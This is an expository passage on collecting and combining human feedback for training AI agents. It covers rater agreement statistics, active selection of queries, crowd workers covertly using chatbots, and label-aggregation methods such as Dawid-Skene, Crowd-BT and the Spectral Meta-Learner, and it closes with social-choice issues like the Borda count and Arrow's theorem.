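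Raters agree more when they judge whether an agent finished its task. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged agents that operate a computer, and a second student repeated 30% of the work for each of three agents. Raw agreement was 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6%, with kappas of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86. The third agent had the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, because nearly all its trajectories received the same verdict, which put chance agreement at about 90%. Raw agreement in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* was lower, at 88.4%, but successes and failures were almost evenly split, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.77, about the same as the second agent's.

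Raters agree much less on which of two trajectories is better. In *PADMÉ* (2026), groups of three people chose the better trajectory by a given criterion, with no ties allowed. All three made the same choice on 77 of 150 pairs (51%), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement among any number of raters, was 0.35. Alpha was 0.74 in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where three raters per item labelled how agents recognised and responded to risks. Those raters had worked through the definitions together before starting. The researchers also dropped eight items, mostly because the request was unclear or several labels were defensible, which would have raised alpha a little.

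### More clips or more raters

Suppose the travel company can afford 10,000 labels, and its raters are right about a clip 70% of the time. It could label 10,000 clips once each, or 2,000 clips five times each and take the majority verdict. If the raters' errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Now suppose that every rater misreads the same 20% of clips, perhaps because those clips don't show that the cheaper hotels were full. To be right 70% of the time overall, each rater must be right on 87.5% of the other clips. Adding raters can correct the scattered mistakes on those other clips, but not the mistakes that every rater makes.

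| Raters per clip | Clips labelled | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 20% misread by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 3,333 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 1,111 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 400 | 98% | 80% |

Agreement rates would mislead the company about which crowd it had. Two raters with independent errors would agree on only 58% of clips, while two with the shared blind spot would agree on about 83%, because they always agree on the clips they both misread. The crowd with the blind spot would therefore look more reliable, even though more labels wouldn't correct its shared errors. The company would instead have to show raters more of the trajectory, rewrite the instructions, recruit people who know something the others don't, or have an expert check a random sample.

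For training a reward model, labelling more clips is usually better than collecting more labels per clip. The model learns from patterns across many clips, so random mistakes partly cancel even when each clip has one label. By a common approximation, a label's value for training is proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is its accuracy. A single label is then worth 0.16 and a five-person verdict 0.45, so the 10,000 single labels are worth 1,600 in total and the 2,000 verdicts about 900. The calculation assumes that mistakes are random and that new clips cost nothing. If every clip requires an hour on a real robot, paying more people to judge the same clips makes more sense.

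Labelling a clip several times is worthwhile when somebody will rely on the individual verdict. For example, the company needs to be sure of the answers to its hidden test questions and of any booking for which it may discipline a supplier. A reasonable compromise is to label most clips once and a random sample several times to measure disagreement. The students in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did much the same, and a third student settled disagreements in the repeated part.

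### Choosing which behaviours to send out

If the travel agent already books simple return flights well, labels on 500 more such bookings will teach it little. Active selection sends raters the behaviours that the agent or reward model is least certain about.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with a simple model of rater reliability. Raters mark single actions as right or wrong, and each rater has a consistency level C, the chance that their mark is correct. If a rater has marked an action right d more times than wrong, the odds that it is the best action change by a factor of:

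(C / (1 − C))^d

For a rater with C = 0.8 and d = 2, the factor is 4², or 16. A rater who guesses has C = 0.5 and a factor of 1, so their marks have no effect. If C is 0.3, the factor for one favourable mark is 0.43, so the method treats that rater's approval as evidence against the action. The method estimates each rater's C during training and uses it to weight their marks.

The method combines these marks with the agent's own estimates of how much reward each action brings, treating an estimate as less certain if the agent has seldom tried the action. This gives a probability p that the action is the best of the N available. The method then calculates how uncertain that probability is:

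p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

H = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p′)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that here runs from 0 to 1. Ordinary entropy for a yes-or-no question is highest at 50%, but an agent that knows nothing about four airlines gives each a 25% chance of being the best one to search. The first formula therefore rescales p so that, with four options, 25% counts as complete uncertainty. H is then 1 when p is 25%, 0.81 when p is 50%, and 0.22 when p is 90%. After each attempt at the task, the method asks for feedback on the actions with the highest H.

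The experiments used no human feedback, only four simulated raters with consistency levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The researchers trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning and treated its choices as the right answers. In one test, agents chose insulin doses to control the blood sugar of virtual diabetes patients. The table gives the percentage of time that blood sugar stayed in the healthy range during training.

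| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Having any feedback added 13 to 24 points, and choosing which actions to ask about added another 5 to 8. In simple games, choosing clearly helped on a frozen-lake map where the agent had to pass through narrow gates, but made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. Erskine and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about which action is best doesn't matter much when several are acceptable. For example, an AI agent booking travel would waste a rater's time by asking which of two equally good hotels to choose.

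The simulated raters also had an advantage over real ones because their error rate was the same for every question. Real people probably make more mistakes on close calls, and the entropy rule may well pick many of those.

In a small but more encouraging test with real people, Yuan and colleagues collected 100 crowd comparisons for each of three ways of choosing clips, on two tasks. One method started with 20 random pairs, trained several reward models on them, and then twice picked the 40 pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. It scored 64 on a maze task, against 47 for random pairs, and 63 on a jumping robot, against 43. Choosing pairs by the entropy of the predicted preference scored 63 on the maze but only 45 on the robot. Disagreement between models probably worked better because it is a more direct sign that they lack data, whereas a prediction near 50–50 can also mean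 that the two clips are equally good. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

The teaching contest used active selection to rank agents. Lin and colleagues gave priority to pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, and later to agents near the cut-off for third place. A pair could receive at most two more comparisons than the least-tested pair.

Labels on selected cases give a distorted picture of an agent's overall quality. If the travel company sends raters only doubtful bookings and they reject 40% of them, the agent's failure rate across all bookings may be far lower. The company needs a separate random sample to measure that rate.

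### Raters who secretly use AI

If three of five raters paste a booking into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, the majority vote is the chatbot's. Developers also use models as graders openly, but here they are paying for human judgement and don't know they aren't getting it.

Crowd workers began using language models to do their tasks soon after chatbots became popular. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarise medical abstracts used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at about 30% and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use AI and by making copying harder.

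By 2025 the rate of suspected AI use depended heavily on the marketplace. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two sites and flagged people who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Everyone had an approval rating above 98% from earlier clients, so this common recruiting filter offered little protection. On Mechanical Turk, 41% also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them weren't working independently.

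A larger study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar rate on Prolific. It compared keystrokes with answer length for 928 participants in mid-2025, and about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. These participants did better than honest ones on the studies' tasks, so a developer who keeps only the top scorers could end up selecting for AI use.

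AI agents that complete the whole job without a person are a separate problem, and estimates of how common they are conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and puts agents at 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The higher figures could include careless people, who may also fail such tests. Both studies found large differences between platforms, so choosing the platform carefully is one of the more useful precautions.

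All these figures come from surveys and writing tasks. The closest evidence on rating work doesn't include a percentage. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI. According to a summary in Scottish Legal News, *And finally… slop to it*, these contractors assessed users' prompts and chatbot responses.

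Deterrents don't reliably stop raters from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use it, the share flagged fell from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Suspected AI users took longer than the others, so fast completion times did not identify them.

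Text and keystrokes are of little use when a rater only clicks "approve" or "reject". For this case, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a check in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer has a language model answer the same questions as the raters, then groups the items by the model's answer. Within each group, the method scores how much more often a rater's answer matches a colleague's when both judged the same item than when they judged different items.

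Suppose the model approves 100 bookings, and two careful raters both reject the same 20. They always agree when judging the same booking. Their labels for two different bookings picked at random would match about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so each rater scores the difference, 0.32. A rater who copies the model approves all 100 and agrees with a careful rater 80% of the time, whether their labels are for the same booking or different ones, and so scores zero. Someone who clicks at random also scores about zero.

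The check works only if people share some judgement that the model lacks. The researchers found such shared judgement in two sets of subjective labels when the developer and the cheating rater used the same model, and the method then worked better than the alternatives on mixed crowds. But they simulated the cheating, and they warn that someone who forms an honest opinion first and then decides when to copy the model may be much harder to catch without checking many answers against the truth.

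## Combining labels when some raters are wrong

Some questions about an agent's work have a right answer, such as whether a hotel costs more than the travel policy allows. When raters disagree about one of these, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer needs a rule for deciding which answer to record.

### Majority vote and better weights

The simplest rule is to record whatever most raters said. It gives everyone an equal vote, which wastes information when some raters are much better than others. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is:

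0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.79

The company would get better answers from the first rater alone.

We can find better weights by assuming that a booking is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone rates it. A rater with accuracy a approves a good booking with probability a and a bad one with probability 1 − a, so an approval multiplies the odds that the booking is good by a/(1 − a). That factor is 9 for the first rater and 1.5 for each of the others. A rejection divides the odds by the same factor. If the first rater approves and the other two reject, the odds that the booking is good are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. A majority vote would reject the booking, and would be wrong in four out of five such cases.

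Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight:

w = ln(a / (1 − a))

The three weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. Approvals count as positive and rejections as negative, and the sign of the total gives the answer. The first rater always decides the result here, because 2.20 is more than the other two weights combined (0.82). It would take six 60% raters voting together to overrule the first rater. Weighting does more than follow the best rater when the crowd has one 90% rater and four 70% raters, whose weights are 0.85 each. The four can overrule the best rater, but only if they all agree. In this second crowd, the weighted vote is right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rater alone and 89% for a simple majority.

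A rater who is right only 10% of the time, perhaps because they think 1 is the top of the scale, gets a weight of −2.20. Once the developer reverses this rater's labels, they are as informative as those of a rater who is right 90% of the time.

A single accuracy figure can also hide how differently a rater performs on good and bad items. Suppose a rater approves 99% of good bookings but also half of the bad ones. Their approval only about doubles the odds that a booking is good, while their rejection divides the odds by 50. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, give the general formula, which uses separate accuracies for good and bad items.

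### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Hidden test questions can measure each rater's accuracy, but only if somebody knows the answers. Without known answers, we can still estimate accuracy from the raters' agreement with one another.

Write an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1, and let q be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that a perfect rater has q = 1 and a guesser has q = 0. Assume that half the bookings are good and that each rater is equally accurate on good and bad ones. The product of two raters' labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the average product is:

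[a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)] − [a₁(1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁)a₂] = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = q₁q₂

The three raters above have q values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The company can't see these, but it can see the average products, which are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two products that involve the first rater and dividing by the third leaves q₁²:

q₁² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

So q₁ is 0.8, each of the others is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, and the accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%.

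But q values of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 would give the same three products. Raters who are mostly wrong can agree with each other as often as raters who are mostly right, so the company has to assume that most raters do better than chance, or check a few answers.

It also needs many shared bookings, because the standard error of an average product is about one over the square root of the number of bookings. With 100 bookings, the estimate for the two weaker raters would be 0.04 give or take 0.10, which is useless, while with 10,000 it would be 0.04 give or take 0.01.

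If most bookings are good, chance agreement inflates these products, as it does raw agreement rates. Parisi and colleagues therefore use the covariance, which subtracts chance agreement. The covariance equals the product of the q values times 1 − b². Each q is now based on the rater's average accuracy over the two kinds of booking, and b is the share of good bookings minus the share of bad ones. When 90% of bookings are good, 1 − b² is 0.36, so the company has less evidence for telling its raters apart if its travel agent seldom fails.

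### Dawid and Skene's alternating estimates

The oldest widely used method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often different observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

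1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses as an answer key to calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to calculate a probability for each possible answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A booking that is 80% likely to be good now counts as 0.8 of a good booking and 0.2 of a bad one.

With the same three raters, plenty of bookings and a single accuracy for each rater, the majority vote makes the first rater look 82% accurate and the other two 76% each. If those figures were right, the two weaker raters would agree on 64% of bookings, but they agree on only 52%. Each round of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", reduces this mismatch. After five rounds the estimates are 77% for the first rater and 64% for each of the others, and the first rater's label outweighs the other two combined for the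 first time. Further rounds move the estimates towards the true values of 90% and 60%.

Each round of estimation makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on estimates that no small change would improve, even when much better ones exist. The outcome can therefore depend on the first guess, as Parisi and colleagues point out.

### Weighting comparisons

Comparisons raise a further problem, because the developer wants to place hundreds of itineraries on one scale and most pairs never get a vote. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to deal with unreliable raters. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a number η, the chance that they report the true preference. If the plain model gives itinerary A a probability p of beating B, the rater chooses A with probability:

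ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

With p at 73%, a rater with η = 0.9 chooses A 68% of the time, one with η = 0.5 chooses it half the time, and one with η = 0.1 chooses it 32% of the time. The second rater's votes have no effect on the scores, and the third rater's votes count against the option they chose. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to setting η = 0.95 for everyone.

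Crowd-BT starts by treating every rater as fully reliable (η = 1) and finds the scores that best fit the votes. It then holds the scores fixed while adjusting the η values, and keeps alternating between these two steps. It also adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one. Without this item, an itinerary that had won all its comparisons would get an infinite score.

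Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated items and 100 simulated raters, with ten raters judging each of 400 pairs. The table gives the percentage of item pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Raters' average accuracy | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone at first | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| 83% | 89 | 92 | 92 |
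| 67% | 80 | 87 | 87 |
| 50% | 54 | 85 | 85 |
| 33% | 17 | 11 | 90 |
| 17% | 14 | 12 | 88 |

Crowd-BT amplifies the crowd's overall tendency, whether right or wrong. When raters averaged 50% accuracy, the plain scores slightly favoured the correct order, and Crowd-BT turned them into a good ranking. If they had slightly favoured the reverse order, it would presumably have produced a bad one. At 33% accuracy, it made a bad ranking worse unless it began with each rater's results on five pairs whose order was already known. For 100 raters, that adds 500 labels to the original 4,000, which seems worthwhile to learn whether the crowd favours the correct order.

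The gains on real data were much smaller. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents from 624 people, who judged which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, and plain Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores did worse, at 66.9%, probably because it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote.

They also had the program choose which rater should judge each pair. If it ignored the value of learning about the raters, its rankings improved quickly and then got worse, because it kept sending pairs to bad raters it hadn't identified.

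Crowd-BT assumes that a rater is just as likely to misreport an obvious preference as a close one. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the difference in scores by the rater's competence β, which runs from −1 for a reversed rater to 1 for an ideal one. This seems closer to how people make mistakes, since a rater with β = 0.5 prefers the better itinerary 62% of the time when the scores differ by 1.0 and 95% of the time when they differ by 6.0.

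On real data, the choice of formula made little difference. For 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, Shejole and colleagues' method and Crowd-BT each ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for plain Bradley–Terry. On the reading passages, Crowd-BT did best with 70.0%, followed by Shejole and colleagues' method with 69.6% and plain Bradley–Terry with 68.0%. Bad raters had already been removed from the face data using known-answer questions, so weighting raters by reliability had little left to correct. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the crowd, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while the reliability-weighted methods declined far less.

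None of these versions handles every kind of bad rater well. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) note in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that someone who always clicks the left-hand option matches the truth about half the time, so Crowd-BT treats them as a guesser and ignores them. The model in their paper estimates how strongly each rater responds to irrelevant features such as screen position, so it can still use any real judgement in that rater's answers.

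### The Spectral Meta-Learner

Parisi and colleagues avoid the alternating steps. They compute a table of the covariances between every pair of raters. If the raters' errors are independent, each entry is the product of the two raters' q values, apart from a common factor. They then find the list of numbers, one per rater, whose products best reproduce the table. This list is called the leading eigenvector, and their method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, uses its numbers as voting weights.

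These weights are proportional to q, which only approximates the log-odds. The three raters' weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.2, so the first rater still outweighs the other two combined. But the approximation gives too little weight to very accurate raters. Five 60% raters, with a combined weight of 1.0, can overrule a 99% rater with a weight of 0.98, even though the odds are 13 to 1 that the 99% rater is right. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly when one rater is far more accurate than the rest.

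In their simulations, 100 raters with average accuracies between 30% and 80% each answered 600 questions. The rater with the largest weight was the most accurate one at least 80% of the time. The weighted answers were also significantly more accurate than a majority vote, and using them as the starting point for Dawid and Skene's procedure improved accuracy little. The team also ran tests on 17 real datasets, with 33 machine-learning programs as raters instead of people. In these tests, Dawid and Skene's procedure did at least as well starting from the spectral answers as from a majority vote.

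### Training robots on combined labels

Better labels matter to a developer only if they produce a better agent. Chhan and colleagues tested whether they do, using a method called Crowd-PrefRL. It uses the Spectral Meta-Learner to combine a crowd's votes on each pair of clips into one label, trains a reward model on those labels, and then trains the agent with that model.

All the raters were simulated. Each judged clips by the task's true reward, but with a different amount of randomness, slightly less weight on earlier steps, and a chance of up to 20% of pressing the wrong button. This gave most raters error rates between 15% and 40%, roughly the range an earlier study had found in people.

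The researchers first created 100 crowds of 7 raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15 for a simulated walking robot. The spectral labels had fewer errors than the majority-vote labels in about 90% of crowds. The difference was usually between zero and four percentage points, and it grew as the raters' error rates varied more. In nearly all crowds, the spectral labels were also more accurate than the best single rater's labels.

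Chhan and colleagues then trained agents on three tasks: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running robot. With a crowd of 15, the spectral labels were about four points more accurate than majority votes, and agents trained on the spectral labels did better in all three tasks. In the two walking tasks, they did nearly as well as agents trained on perfect labels. With a second crowd, the two methods gave similar labels and the benefit was minimal. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small improvements compound, because a better reward model early in training leads to better behaviour, which the crowd judges next.

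These results are encouraging but preliminary. The researchers chose the first crowd because the spectral method did well on it. They ran each method ten times per task and dropped the two best and two worst runs. They compared agents trained on spectral labels with agents trained on majority or perfect labels, but not with agents trained on the best rater's labels, so they showed an advantage over the best rater only for the labels themselves. Every rater also had to judge every pair, which takes 15 labels per comparison in a crowd of 15.

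Another experiment tested whether the weights could reveal groups of raters with different aims. Eleven simulated raters judged a hopping robot by how fast it moved forward, and four judged it by how high it jumped. After 25,000 steps of training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of roughly zero. After 100,000 steps, the robot's better attempts were both faster and higher, so the groups agreed on which clips were better and the weights no longer separated them. A developer who shows raters only clips on which everyone agrees could therefore miss a minority with a different aim.

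With 150 raters split 110 to 40, an automatic clustering method also found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. When the researchers combined labels within each of the two groups, the error was about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority. Researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether such a minority is mistaken or wants something different.

### Inconsistent and reversed raters

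Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, leave the labels unchanged and make the reward model less sensitive to contradictions among them. They simulated 100 raters who differed in how randomly they chose, how short-sighted they were, how often they made mistakes and how readily they called a tie, and picked one at random to judge each comparison.

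Their reward model converts each step of behaviour into an internal code, then turns the code into a reward. A penalty pulls all the codes towards the same fixed distribution, so the model treats two steps very differently only when the evidence is strong. The researchers also train several reward models and give more weight to those whose codes for a step are furthest from the fixed distribution, which they take as a sign of confidence.

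The baseline was PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for training agents on comparisons. PEBBLE scored about 1,000 on a walking task with perfect labels, but about half that with the inconsistent crowd's labels. Adding the new method brought the score almost back to its original level. The penalty had to be unusually strong. On the running robot, raising it from 1 to 10 increased the score from about 200 to 400, and raising it to 100 increased the score to nearly 600. The method doesn't use raters' identities, so it is useful for anonymous data but can't identify a particular rater who is always wrong.

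Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use much the same formula as Shejole and colleagues, but replace the fixed list of item scores with a reward model that can score new behaviour. They give each rater a trust value, which rises when the rater's labels agree with the current reward model and falls when they don't. If the trust value becomes negative, the method reverses the rater's labels. Raters don't have to judge the same clips, because their labels are all compared with the same reward model.

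The method has the same mirror-image problem as the agreement formula. Reversing both the reward and the trust in every rater leaves the predicted labels unchanged but trains the agent to do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting with zero reward for everything and equal trust in every rater, so that the majority determines which way the reward first moves.

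In tests without an agent, with three reliable simulated raters and one reversed rater, the zero start found the right direction in all 200 runs, while a large random starting reward did so in only 36%. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the zero start never found it. In tests of every possible mix of reliable, random and reversed raters in a crowd of ten, the zero start succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

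With one reversed rater among four, a robot arm trained with the new method to sweep an object into a target succeeded about 85% of the time. Plain PEBBLE stayed near zero, and RIME, an algorithm that filters out suspicious labels, reached roughly half the new method's rate. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since RIME wasn't designed for raters who are always wrong.

Reversed raters were sometimes more useful than random ones. With 500 comparisons from two reliable and three random raters, a walking robot scored 263. Replacing one random rater with a reversed one raised the score to 533. The gap had closed by the time 3,000 comparisons were used, and each score is an average of only five runs. Raters who reverse only some of their answers are less useful, and the method gives them little weight. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that the method could override people who disagree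 because they legitimately want something else.

### Copied answers, shared mistakes and thin data

The weights can be wrong even when most raters are honest. Suppose the two 60% raters from the first example start copying each other. Their average product rises from 0.04 to 1, while their products with the 90% rater stay at 0.16. The formula now gives q₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, so it estimates the 90% rater's accuracy at 58% and the copiers' at 100%.

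Larger crowds have some protection against colluding raters. Parisi and colleagues simulated a group of raters who aimed at their own shared set of false answers. When this group made up 20% of the crowd, the Spectral Meta-Learner still gave nearly perfect answers and clearly beat majority vote. If the colluders' answers are unrelated to the truth, the method gives those answers no weight, given enough data, as long as the honest raters have the larger sum of squared q values. For the colluders, q measures how closely they follow their shared answers.

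A small group of colluders can break that condition. Suppose 86 honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and 14 colluders all submit the same random answers. Each honest rater contributes 0.4², or 0.16, for a total of 13.8. Each colluder contributes 1, for a total of 14. The method would follow the colluders and be right half the time, while a simple majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. The company should look for raters who agree suspiciously often before it calculates any weights. Raters who copy the same chatbot are an obvious example, though their answers will usually be better than random.

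Honest raters who share a blind spot can cause the same trouble, because the methods treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give less weight to the raters who were right. Parisi and colleagues suggest accounting for each item's difficulty, but this would not reveal the right answer when nearly everyone misreads a booking.

Many crowds also supply too few labels per person to estimate each rater's accuracy reliably. A rater who is right 80% of the time and judges ten bookings has an 11% chance of getting all ten right and a 12% chance of getting six or fewer. Even with a perfect answer key, a score of ten would give the rater infinite weight, while six or fewer would make them look mediocre at best. Practical methods therefore pull extreme estimates back towards a typical value.

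Shejole and colleagues simulated dividing 25,000 comparisons among increasing numbers of raters, from 500 people giving 50 labels each to 8,000 giving about three each. Every method performed worse as the labels per rater fell, and Crowd-BT declined more sharply than their own method. In separate tests without reversed raters, methods that estimate reliability did better than equal weighting when labels were plentiful but slightly worse when they were scarce. Equal weights may therefore be the better choice for a crowd of well-meaning volunteers who each give only a few labels.

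## Combining judgements when raters want different things

Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense only when a question has a right answer. When raters disagree because their tastes differ, somebody has to decide whose wishes the agent will follow. A developer who fits one reward model to everybody's votes makes that decision, often without noticing.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an early direct flight to a later one with a connection. The Bradley–Terry model gives the early flight a score 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). This reflects the vote accurately, but an agent trained only to maximise the score will book the early flight every time, even for the 40% of travellers who prefer the later one.

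Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the agent's earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of choosing an option by e^(t × reward). Here t is the strength of the training, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the agent used to choose the two flights equally often, its new odds of booking the early one are (60/40)^t. It books the early flight 60% of the time when t is 1, 88% when t is 5, and 98% when t is 10.

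### The majority's choice and the compromise

With three options, even the meaning of "what the crowd wants" becomes unclear. Suppose the travel agent could book without asking (A), ask one question first (B), or ask for approval at every step (C). Of 100 users, 51 are in a hurry and rank A first, then B, then C. The other 49 want some control and rank B first, then C, then A.

| Behaviour | Head-to-head votes | Rank points | Bradley–Terry score |
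|---|---|---|---|
| A: never asks | Beats B 51–49, beats C 51–49 | 102 | 0.00 |
| B: asks once | Loses to A 49–51, beats C 100–0 | 149 | 0.71 |
| C: asks at every step | Loses to A 49–51, loses to B 0–100 | 49 | −0.80 |

A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. But B wins easily under the Borda count, which gives each option two points for every first place and one for every second place. An option's points equal the total number of head-to-head votes it receives, so B's 149 points are its 49 votes against A plus its 100 against C.

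The Bradley–Terry scores, fitted to all three votes equally, rank the options in the same order as the Borda count. They imply that 67% of users would choose B over A, but only 49% would. A model with one score per option can't reproduce two near-ties and a unanimous result, so the best fit puts A between the other two options and gets all three votes somewhat wrong.

We can't tell from rankings alone which option would do more good. Suppose 51 raters prefer A and 49 prefer B, with satisfaction measured from 0 to 1. If the 51 get 1.0 from A and 0.9 from B, while the 49 get nothing from A and 1.0 from B, then B averages 0.95 and A only 0.51. The rankings would be the same if the 51 got just 0.1 from B and the 49 got 0.9 from A, but then A would average 0.95 and B only 0.54.

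### Why reward models follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count when raters' answers depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were following, or a passing mood.

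The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the votes. Otherwise, raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so options with higher actual win rates get higher scores. The result assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a separate score for each option, conditions that real reward models only approximate.

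Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why this matters with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and annoys everyone else enough to lose them 1 point each. If 20% of users have low incomes, including it benefits users by an average of 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), yet it loses the vote 80–20, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

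The Borda count also depends on which other options raters see. If the travel company drops C from the comparisons, A beats B 51–49, so B wins only when C is included, even though every user ranks C below B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this problem worse because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies can change the scores. One remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody then has to define how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

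### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Choosing the Condorcet winner would avoid this dependence on C, but some crowds don't have one. Suppose a third of users rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each user is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Bradley–Terry gives all three options the same score, as it would if every user were indifferent between them.

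Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings escapes such trouble altogether. With three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
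- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, as dropping C shows. Majority voting meets the third condition but breaks the first, because it can produce a cycle. A developer who combines a diverse crowd's rankings of behaviours into a single ranking therefore has to give up at least one condition.

The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that a particular crowd has no good compromise. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, or when everyone's preferences fit a simple pattern, for example if each traveller has an ideal price and likes hotels less the further their price is from it. It also doesn't cover methods that combine something other than rankings, such as the two in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which use numerical scores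 or probabilities. With numerical scores, though, the developer has to decide whether one person's 0.9 means the same as another's.

### Requiring the reward model to respect agreement

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) begins with the properties a combined reward should have. Pareto optimality means that if every rater prefers X to Y, X gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency means that if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward produces that ranking.

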